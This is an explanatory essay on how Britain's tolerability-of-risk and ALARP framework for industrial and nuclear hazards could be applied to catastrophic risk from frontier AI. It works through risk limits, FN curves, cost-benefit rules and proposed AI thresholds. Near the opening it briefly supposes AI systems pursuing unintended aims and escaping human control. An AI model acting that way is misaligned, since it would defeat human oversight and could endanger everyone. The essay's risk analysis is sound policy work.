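# Weighing catastrophic AI risk against AI's benefits with tolerability of risk frameworks

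## What "tolerable risk" means and how British regulators came to use it

Some activities bring large benefits but carry a small chance of catastrophe. A nuclear power station supplies many people with electricity, but a very bad accident at one could kill hundreds and ruin the land around it. British safety regulators use the tolerability of risk framework (TOR) to decide whether such an activity goes ahead, on what conditions, and how much more its operator should spend on making it safer. The framework sorts risks into three regions. Regulators refuse some risks whatever the benefit. They allow others for the sake of a benefit, provided the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rest are so small that regulators would not usually ask the operator to reduce them further. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, wrote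 the framework for nuclear power in 1988 and later extended it to everything it regulates.

Frontier AI poses the same problem on a larger scale. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, which can write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Supporters expect them to speed up progress in medicine and science and make the world richer, while critics and many developers fear several kinds of catastrophe. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack the computer systems behind power, water and finance. A small group might use AI to seize power that nobody could take back. AI systems might also pursue aims their makers never intended and escape human control, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. These outcomes differ enormously in scale, so a figure for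 "catastrophic risk" from AI means little unless readers know which harm it refers to.

### Risk to one person and risk to society

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean a likelihood or a bad outcome. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which the regulator wrote for the general public, uses the word for the combination of the probability of a specified harm in a specified period and the severity of that harm, so a single number can't fully describe a risk. A hazard is the thing that could cause the harm. A tank of chlorine, for example, is a hazard however well it is sealed.

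Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed by a given hazard. To estimate it for a plant, analysts list the important ways the plant could fail and how often each is likely to happen. They work out how much toxic or radioactive material each failure would release, how much of it would reach a hypothetical person at a fixed spot given the local weather, and how likely that dose would be to kill them. If failure *i* happens *f*ᵢ times a year on average and would kill that person with probability *p*ᵢ, the individual risk is approximately the sum of *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all the failures, so long as failures are rare.

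Societal risk is the chance of events that kill many people at once or do wider harm to society. An invented example shows why regulators want to measure it as well as individual risk. A thousand people live around a chemical works that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill them all. Another thousand, scattered across the country, each have a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in a gas fire at home. The individual risk is the same in both groups, and each group averages one death every thousand years. But only the chemical works could kill all thousand people at once. HSE observed that people take one such accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because it brings disruption, fear, loss of land and questions about who was responsible.

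HSE would have liked to capture all this in a quantity it called "detriment". It would have assigned a value to the human, financial and political harm from each possible accident, multiplied that by the accident's probability, and added up the results. Society could then have compared the detriment of nuclear power with that of coal, or weighed either against its benefits. But HSE admitted in 1992 that there was no agreed way to do the accounting. It used a cruder method instead, which was to pick an accident that would kill a given number of people, estimate its probability, and compare that with dangers the country already lived with. The framework has therefore handled individual risk much better than societal risk from the start, which makes it awkward to apply to AI, where the feared catastrophes are societal almost by definition.

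### Tolerable is weaker than acceptable

HSE says people accept a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty well as it is. Most people accept the risk of lightning, which kills about one person in ten million each year, and take only a few simple precautions against it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to secure a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continue to review it and reduce it where possible. They therefore have grounds to stop tolerating it if the controls slip or the benefit disappears.

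HSE's later statement of the scheme, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually called R2P2, defines a tolerable risk slightly differently, as one that "society as a whole" is willing to live with. HSE added that some individuals might still object to having the risk imposed on them, so a risk can be tolerable even if a particular neighbour of the plant never agreed to it.

### Three tests and three regions

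In 1992, HSE summarised the regulation of industrial risk as three tests, which it thought were close to what people do in daily life. Is the risk so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that it must be refused altogether? Is the risk already so small, or has the operator reduced it so far, that no further precaution is necessary? If neither is true, has the operator reduced the risk to the lowest practicable level, given the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further?

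The opening test gives two separate grounds for refusing an activity, and one of them hardly depends on probability. HSE repeated the point in 2001, writing that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A regulator who applied that ground could refuse an activity with only a tiny chance of an extreme outcome, which would include frontier AI if the warnings about extinction are right.

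Each test corresponds to a region of a triangle that HSE drew in R2P2, with risk rising towards the top. In the **unacceptable** region, regulators rule the activity out unless its operator can reduce the risk enough or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Emergency crews saving lives, for example, may have to face risks this high for a short time. In the **tolerable** region, people put up with a risk for jobs, cheaper goods, convenience or services such as electricity and water. They expect in return that the operator has assessed the risk on the best available evidence, has made it ALARP, and periodically checks whether new knowledge or techniques would allow it to be reduced further. In the **broadly acceptable** region, regulators usually leave the operator alone, though the operator must still by law take any reasonably practicable precaution.

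HSE gave numerical guidelines for the boundaries for risks of death. For example, a member of the public should bear at most a one in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant. A hazard that adds very little to any individual's risk can still sit near the top of the triangle, because its position also depends on what HSE calls societal concerns. These include societal risk, unfairness to vulnerable groups, and the loss of trust in government that would follow a disaster.

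### From a coal mine to every workplace

The legal root of the scheme is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along a mine roadway when its unsupported side collapsed and killed him. The Court of Appeal had to decide what it meant for preventing such a fall to be "reasonably practicable". It held that the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and that an employer could decline a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, still cites the case in its guidance on keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

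Parliament built the principle into general law a quarter of a century later. Lord Robens, who led a review of workplace safety in the early 1970s, had concluded that adding more regulations and inspectors could not keep workplaces safe, and that the people who create a risk should carry the main responsibility for controlling it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 therefore requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". It leaves them considerable freedom over how to do so, while HSE checks compliance and enforces the law.

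The public could not tell from any of this how much danger the regulators were prepared to allow. Sir Frank Layfield raised that question in 1986, in his report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He therefore recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk. By HSE's own account, the word "tolerable" was new in this setting. Officials had tended to leave such matters to experts, some of whom openly said that most people only wished to believe there was no risk.

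HSE published its answer in February 1988 and invited comments. Michael Barnes, who conducted the next nuclear inquiry, at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely, and HSE published a revised version in 1992. By then regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial dangers. HSE proposed a general version in 1999, received more than 150 responses, and issued R2P2 in 2001 as its method for all risks under the 1974 Act, a law broad enough to raise questions about golf courses and pop concerts. The numbers were harder to apply to other risks than the reasoning was. HSE warned that its criterion for accidents with many deaths came from industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and AI has much less in common with those installations than dams or stadiums do.

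HSE's inspectors still work this way, according to the web edition of HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in July 2024. For nuclear power, the government is reconsidering the approach. In the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, named risk aversion among the main causes of high cost and delay. One of the review's recommendations, NEI Magazine reported, was that the government should take over from individual regulators in defining the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers agreed in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that the system had become overly cautious. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, they promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. They expect to complete the reforms by the end of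 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some clarifications of risk definitions were already more than 90 days late.

### Equity, utility and technology

In R2P2, HSE also explains why the scheme is structured as it is. HSE found that regulators draw on three "pure" criteria, each of which gives poor results if they apply it in every case.

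An equity criterion assumes that every person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this means setting a limit that nobody's risk may exceed, whatever others would gain. Regulators who enforce such a limit tend to reason from worst cases, overestimate the danger, and require disproportionately expensive safety measures. A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents, usually in money. This avoids disproportionate spending but sets no upper limit on risk, so a person could face a very high risk because reducing it was expensive. A technology criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances. HSE objected that this would require furniture workshops to be as clean as factories that make medicines.

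The framework uses all three. Equity governs the top of the triangle, where the limit protects each person however large the benefit to everyone else. Utility is the main criterion in the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, with a deliberate bias towards safety. Technology supplements both throughout, mostly as "good practice", the precautions that the law, official guidance or an industry's own standards already recognise. HSE expects operators to meet good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates, and in most cases finds that this is enough.

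For a new hazard there may be no good practice to copy. HSE foresaw this and called for a fresh assessment of the risks and options in such cases. Decisions about new hazards therefore depend more on probability estimates, even though there is less experience to base them on. This is the case for frontier AI.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The utility criterion in this scheme applies to safety measures, not to the activity itself. Suppose a factory could install a £5 million system that makes an explosion less likely. Whether it must do so depends on the system's cost and the harm it would prevent, and the calculation is the same whether the factory makes insulin or fireworks. Whether the factory should exist at all depends on the value of what it makes, the danger that remains after every precaution, and what people could do instead. A factory can therefore pass one test and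 fail the other. A fireworks factory might take every sensible precaution and still not be worth the danger to the school next door, while an insulin factory whose benefits far outweigh its risk might still break the law because it lacks a £200 machine guard.

HSE's wording has not always kept these apart. Its third test in 1992 mentions the benefits of accepting the risk together with the cost of reducing it, whereas the court in *Edwards* weighed only the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. HSE was clear, though, about who should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, and ended its 1992 document by leaving that to Parliament and the public. In R2P2 it again left the political system to decide whether an activity "should be entertained in the first place", reasoning that large projects redistribute benefits and burdens. A dam, for example, endangers the people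 below it and supplies people far away, and engineers have no special authority to settle whether that is fair.

When the proposed precaution is to delay or stop an activity, judging the precaution also requires valuing the activity, because the sacrifice includes the benefits people would lose. This comes up often with frontier AI, because some people propose pausing development. Without a pause, a developer that adopts every safeguard worth the sacrifice has shown only that its precautions are adequate, and somebody else still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth running. HSE could pass that decision to Parliament, whose voters would bear most of the consequences, but the worst outcomes of frontier AI could reach everyone, and no national parliament represents all of those people.

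## Risks refused whatever the benefit

HSE based its upper limits on dangers that people in Britain already lived with. For workers, it looked at the riskiest jobs that large numbers of people did, such as mining at the coal face, roofing and offshore oil work. The statistics had gaps, but an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 seemed to be the most that any sizeable group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, including divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. In 1992 HSE therefore took 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the most that workers should bear for any large part of a working life.

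People who live beside a plant have not chosen the danger, and HSE thought they would expect far more protection than workers. It judged that their limit should be at least ten times stricter, and set it at 1 in 10,000 a year. This happened to match the average person's annual chance of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes had wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry.

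HSE set the limit for broadly acceptable risks at a 1 in a million chance of death a year, about the chance of a fatal electric shock at home. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so a hazard at this level adds very little to it.

These figures reflect risks that people had put up with but might not have agreed to if asked. The upper limits are also generous. In R2P2, HSE admitted that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, which is about a twentieth of the limit. HSE also found that hazards whose risks approach the limits usually raise wider societal concerns, which often matter more in judging whether the hazards are tolerable.

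### Accidents that kill many people

HSE also looked for comparisons for societal risk. One was Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. HSE surveyed the hazards there, and the operators made improvements. HSE calculated that these cut the chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

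The other comparison was the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. Its specification required the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000. HSE drew a rough rule from the two cases. Where a country has little choice about a danger, it should get the yearly chance of a major disaster below 1 in 1,000, and below 1 in 5,000 if possible. Where it has a choice, as with nuclear power, people might reasonably demand a stricter limit.

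In its study of the transport of hazardous materials, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances used the Canvey judgement to set a numerical upper limit for a local community, which was a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 500 people. HSE's own rule in R2P2 is stricter. It treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

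A limit for one size of accident doesn't settle what to do about larger or smaller ones. To cover the full range, analysts draw an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 5 people and happens on average once in 1,000 years, one that kills 60 and happens once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 400 and happens once in 20,000 years. F for 50 or more deaths is the sum of the frequencies of the two larger accidents, about 1 in 6,700 a year, so the plant passes HSE's test for 50 deaths.

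To test the plant against every size of accident, the analyst needs a limit line across the whole graph. The committee drew one with a slope of -1 on logarithmic axes, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. This makes no special allowance for people's horror of very large disasters. HSE did not fix a slope in R2P2, but if the line through its own limit also has a slope of -1, the formula is:

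F = (50 × 1/5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

For 400 deaths, this allows a frequency of 1 in 40,000 a year. The worst accident at the imaginary plant is twice as frequent, so the plant fails after all.

### Extending the line to everyone

The same formula gives a limit for any number of deaths. For an event that kills a million people, the limit is 1 in 100 million a year. For one that kills all 8 billion people, it is 1 in 800 billion a year. An activity run at that level since the universe began would have had less than a 2% chance of killing everyone by now. The committee's limit of 500 deaths gives figures ten times higher, at 1 in 10 million a year for a million deaths and 1 in 80 billion a year for everyone.

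HSE's limit on the risk to an individual member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Each person's risk from an event that kills everybody is the probability that the event happens. Taken alone, the limit would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, or about 1% per century, which is 80 million times the figure from the line.

The gap arises because the individual limit allows each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of death whether the accident would kill one person or a billion. The line limits the average number of deaths from an accident of any given size to 0.01 a year, or one per century, so the permitted probability falls as the number of people killed rises. The two limits are equal for an accident that kills 100 people. Humanity is 80 million times larger than that group, so the line is 80 million times stricter for an accident that would kill everyone.

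HSE did not intend the individual limit to be used alone, because societal concerns count too. But the extended line isn't reliable either. HSE restricted its criterion to major industrial installations, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times the number for which it set the limit. Over that range, even a modest change in the slope greatly changes the limit. With a slope of -2, which expresses a strong aversion to large disasters, the limit for a million deaths would fall from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 trillion.

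The line also counts only deaths, but extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. HSE noted that regulators had no agreed way to weigh irreversible harm to future generations. Including that harm would make the limit stricter, though nobody could realistically demonstrate that a new technology met even the present limit. The calculation also rests on what British ministers thought about one industrial area in Essex, which is weak evidence of what humanity should tolerate.

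The choice between the two limits matters only if the yearly chance of extinction lies between 1 in 800 billion and 1 in 10,000. A 1% yearly chance of extinction from frontier AI would exceed both limits.

### Consequences too extreme to countenance

HSE's other ground for refusing an activity is that its consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are, and it can be applied without numbers. Whether this ground rules out frontier AI depends on whether HSE meant it as a rule for regulators or as a description of how people think.

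A rule based only on the possible consequences would forbid any activity that could conceivably lead to extinction. A developer could not get an exemption by arguing that the chance was one in a trillion, and a regulator would not have to settle disputes over probability. HSE lent this approach some support when it wrote that uncertainty might at times require more attention to the consequences of a hazard than to its likelihood.

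A rule against any activity that might cause extinction, whatever its benefits, would forbid much more than AI. It is easy to imagine how virus research or a new kind of microscopic machine could lead to extinction. Banning AI might also lead to extinction, if a pandemic arrived that AI would have helped to stop. The rule would then forbid both developing AI and banning it, so it would not help a regulator choose between them.

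HSE did not regulate in this way. In 1992 it thought it unreasonable to require proof that a nuclear plant could cope with every imaginable natural event, and it gave the impact of a large meteorite as an example of a very unlikely one. Under its R2P2, employers need consider only hazards that are a "reasonably foreseeable" cause of harm. Whether they must plan for a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

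The remark about extreme consequences also comes from HSE's criticism of the pure utility criterion. HSE named no hazard there and gave no test for when consequences are too extreme. The remark makes better sense as a description of public attitudes that the framework has to accommodate. On that reading, a parliament could ban an activity because of its worst possible outcome, but would not have to.

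The proviso could still rule out frontier AI, because AI's worst outcomes are more foreseeable than a meteorite landing on a power station. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near that high, the numerical limits alone are enough to refuse AI. The proviso would matter only if developers could show that the probability was tiny and people still did not want to run the risk.

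### Limits that people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has suggested an actual number. In the same article, he reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His range falls between the limits derived from HSE's work:

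| Limit | Highest yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people | Average deaths per year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit for the public, read alone | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Russell's range, upper end | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell's range, lower end | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Line through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 80 billion | 0.1 |
| Line through 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

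Both steps of Russell's argument are open to challenge. Nuclear regulators use several limits, and his starting point is among the strictest. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, gives 1 in 10 million as the French and Russian figure for a large release of radioactivity, a worse and rarer event than core damage. If Russell had started from the American figure, the same reasoning would have given a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

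He then treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown. A meltdown would kill far less than a hundredth of humanity, so a limit on extinction risk set in proportion to deaths would be far lower. His extinction limit is best understood as a minimum standard, since almost anyone who accepts his meltdown figure would want at least that much protection from extinction.

Russell added that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Combined with his limit, that implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the loosest limit in the table.

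Zamalloa-Chion compares the tolerance of AI risk with engineering standards. In the United States, hospital designers aim to keep the chance of a sudden and widespread structural failure to about 1 in 10 million a year. Zamalloa-Chion concludes that many people are too comfortable with extinction probabilities far above those that engineers allow for individual lives, but proposes no figure for AI and does not want regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities". Engineers can check a building standard against a long record of how buildings have performed, but AI developers have no such record for extinction. A very strict limit might therefore reward the company most willing to contrive a low estimate.

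Others have proposed limits without specifying the numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest wording that would cap, in percentage points, any increase in the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend categories of expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. If expected harm means probability multiplied by deaths, these categories follow the same principle as a line with a slope of -1, because a one in a million chance of killing a million people counts the same as one certain death.

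In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, offers guidance on how to do this. The paper uses "intolerable" for kinds of severe harm, from biological weapons to large-scale discrimination, whereas HSE uses it for a level of risk. It advises developers to leave a margin of safety, map likelihood against severity, and compare a model's effects with a suitable base case. The paper expressly draws no red lines and offers no definitive likelihoods, and it argues that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

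That leaves open who should choose the number. Behrens and Özcan, writing for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, also propose no number for AI. They compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that in all four, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies choose their own limits and how to measure them. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of good practice. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, so a limit for extinction would be one of several. Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

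The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, judges a plan by comparing it with the alternatives. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not think it safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. He likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

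Comparing that figure with the others requires converting it to the same unit. Spread evenly over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, a 15% chance comes to about 1.2% a year, or 0.1% a month. A ceiling of 0.1% a month therefore permits about the same total risk as one of 15% by 2040, though it sounds much stricter. The actual risk would probably be concentrated at particular times, and "total catastrophe" may include outcomes short of extinction. If the catastrophe were extinction, 1.2% a year would be more than a hundred times HSE's limit for individual members of the public.

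HSE tolerated a higher risk of flooding from the Thames than it would from a new plant because nobody could choose to have no tides. Kokotajlo's reasoning makes sense if superintelligence is unavoidable in the same way. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project hold that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Critics who want a ban see AI as more like the plant, which people can decline to build, and would hold it to a stricter limit. The project takes these critics seriously enough to include a much longer delay, called Plan S, as an option that might be better than its own recommendation.

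### Adding up the risk from many developers

A limit also has to apply to something, such as a model, a company or a whole industry. Suppose ten companies each keep their yearly chance of causing extinction to 1 in 10,000. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

so ten companies that all respect the limit together exceed it tenfold. If the limit applies to each model, and each company releases five models a year, the total is about 1 in 200. The true figure would be lower if the companies shared the same weaknesses, since they would then tend to fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, where one flaw would bring disaster at all ten or at none, the total would be no higher than a single company's risk.

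HSE had faced the same problem with nuclear power. Any reactor in a programme could cause a disaster, so in 1992 HSE argued that the risk from the whole "family of plants" mattered, not just the risk from one. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together be about as likely to kill some hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey Island. For the programme to stay within Canvey's 1 in 5,000 a year, each reactor's share would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000.

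HSE found it hard to turn this reasoning into a rule. In 1988 it had suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from anywhere in a programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. Four years later it still believed there must be a maximum number of reactors, but said it could not specify one because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and competing companies might propose new stations one at a time. It also could not include the French reactors, some of which could in principle harm southern England. HSE therefore applied its limit to each plant and left the total to a broad judgement that would take account of the benefits of nuclear power.

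A risk limit for each nuclear plant does much to protect individuals. Someone who lives beside one plant faces most of their risk from nuclear plants there, and a new plant 300 miles away adds little. An AI system that could kill everyone endangers people wherever they live, so each new company developing one adds its full risk to what every person already bears.

When a regulator limits the risk from each activity, the total risk it permits depends on how it defines an activity. HSE's limit of 50 deaths applies to a "single major industrial activity", which might be all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Under a similar definition, ten AI companies would have ten separate allowances, and a company that split in two would gain another. The dangerous-substances committee calculated a figure for the whole country by multiplying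 the risk per tonne of dangerous material at Canvey by the tonnage that Britain handled, but it could not decide whether a risk above that figure was intolerable or only deserved closer scrutiny. A figure calculated this way rises with the tonnage. If regulators gave AI an allowance for each model or each use, the permitted risk of extinction would likewise grow with the industry.

Limits on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, have the same weakness. Each of ten developers could truthfully report that its model raised the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, while together they raised it by a full point. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a limit for the total and divide it among the developers. Once they had reached that limit, a new company could join only if the others reduced their risk.

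## How far a risk must be reduced

The duty to make a risk ALARP applies to risks of every size, and regulators treat it separately from the three regions. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an operator can fully meet the duty and still be running an unacceptable risk.

### An ALARP decision step by step

ONR's inspectors want answers to two questions. What more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so?

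An operator deciding how far to reduce a risk starts with good practice. ONR counts a practice as good if following it would normally make the risk ALARP, and a good practice need not be the best that anyone has achieved. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' guidance, other published standards and, last, an industry's unwritten practices. For a familiar hazard, following the relevant good practice is usually enough, without any calculation.

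Where good practice is not enough, the operator lists further measures, beginning with the safest. Measures that remove a hazard come first, then those that reduce it, then those that control it. ONR also expects the list to include partial versions of measures that would be too expensive in full.

The operator then estimates what each measure would cost and how much it would lower the risk, using the same starting point for all of them. Costs include money, time and trouble, and any profit lost while the plant is shut. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, also requires operators to subtract their own savings, such as lower spending on replacing wrecked equipment. If a measure shifts some of the risk onto other people, that added risk counts against it.

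The operator must adopt every measure, or combination of measures, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. The duty is ongoing, so a measure that was once too expensive may become compulsory when its price falls.

As a formula, the operator must adopt a measure unless

C > D × Δp × N × V

C is the measure's net cost per year. Δp is how much the measure lowers the yearly probability of the accident, N is the number of people the accident would kill, and V is the value in pounds of preventing one death. Δp × N is the average number of deaths the measure prevents each year. D is the disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit that does not count as gross disproportion. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, gives the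 same rule as a ratio of costs to benefits. A full calculation would also count avoided injuries, evacuation and clean-up as benefits.

Suppose that an accident at a chemical works would kill 60 people, that V is £2 million and that D is 10. A containment system costing £400,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000, which would prevent an average of £12,000 worth of deaths a year. The operator may decline it because it costs more than ten times that amount, which is £120,000. A partial version costing £50,000 a year would lower the chance by 1 in 20,000, so its limit is £60,000. The operator must install this version because it costs less than the limit, even though it costs more than eight times the value of the deaths it would prevent.

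### The disproportion factor and the value of preventing a death

No court has set the factor at which a disproportion becomes gross. HSE holds that the higher the risk, the larger the disproportion must be before it counts as gross. At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for high ones. HSE still has no formula and leaves the factor to judgement in each case.

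Its inspectors of hazardous installations start from a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level, and at least 10 for risks at the upper limit. Some other guidance treats 10 as the top of the range. According to a 2006 UKOPA presentation, the factor is "rarely" more than about 30. Above the upper limit, operators must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, so the factor is effectively infinite.

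HSE updated its value of preventing a death in November 2026. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. A value of this kind makes most sense for small risks spread over many people, not as a price at which anybody would agree to die. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average.

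Thomas (2019) argues that the British figure has lost credibility. He prefers the "J-value", which divides the cost of a measure by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the extra life expectancy the measure brings. A different V might double or halve the results that follow, but for AI the uncertainty about Δp is much larger.

### Applying the formula to a catastrophe

With V at £2 million and D at 10, the rule gives these limits on what a developer would have to spend each year:

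| Reduction in the yearly chance of the event | If it would kill 1 million people | If it would kill all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £200 million | £1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | £2 million | £16 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £20,000 | £160 million |

The £1.6 trillion comes to £200 a year for each person alive, which is the £20 from the earlier example multiplied by the disproportion factor.

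Few safeguards would cost close to that much. A safeguard that costs £100 million a year would pass the test if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by more than 1 in 1.6 billion. Almost any safeguard that works at all would therefore be compulsory, so the test would do little to distinguish important safeguards from trivial ones.

Some measures might still cost more than a firm could pay, since no company has yearly sales of £1.6 trillion. The law does not require everything that can be done. In *Edwards*, which HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal described "reasonably practicable" as a narrower term than "physically possible". But ONR ignores whether an operator can afford a measure and holds large and small firms to the same standard, although it may consider limited means when judging how much time or trouble a measure would involve. If AI developers had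 the same duty, a start-up could not argue that it was too small to protect its model from theft. If it couldn't pay for a required measure, it would have to give up the activity that made the measure necessary.

The rule stops working when the spending limit it sets exceeds world output, which is roughly £90 trillion a year. Lowering the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 1,800 would justify spending all of that, and removing a 1% yearly chance would justify £1.6 quadrillion a year, about 18 times that amount. The rule fails here because it applies a value derived from small risks to large ones. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not have the £1 million that the same value implies they would pay to avoid a 1 in 2 chance.

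### When the possible loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a more extreme version of this problem in 2009, while studying climate change, and called his result the "dismal theorem". In his model, the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people get poorer. He also assumed that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes, so the probability of a ruinous outcome falls only slowly as the ruin gets worse. For example, suppose that each further halving of the world's income is half as likely as the last, but makes an extra pound worth four times as much. Each halving then adds twice as much to the expected value of that pound as the last, and the total is infinite. The model therefore implies that society should sacrifice any amount today to guarantee itself one more pound in the future.

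Weitzman proposed capping the loss at something like the value of civilisation as a whole, rather than recommending unlimited spending. He warned that the answer would depend heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires special assumptions about both the probabilities and the value of money, and that people don't behave as if the slightest chance of extinction justified unlimited spending. Robert Pindyck added that the world faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend without limit on preventing each one, because the money comes from the same income.

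Counting only people alive now caps the ALARP formula at £16 quadrillion (8 billion deaths at £2 million each). Including people who might live in future raises the cap enormously, and there is no obvious place to stop counting.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if deploying an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, an ordinary risk assessment would seem to give the risk infinite severity. They claim that ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk may choose to deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

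This doesn't work as arithmetic. If the severity is infinite, the right-hand side of the formula is also infinite for any measure that lowers the probability at all, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adopting measures forever.

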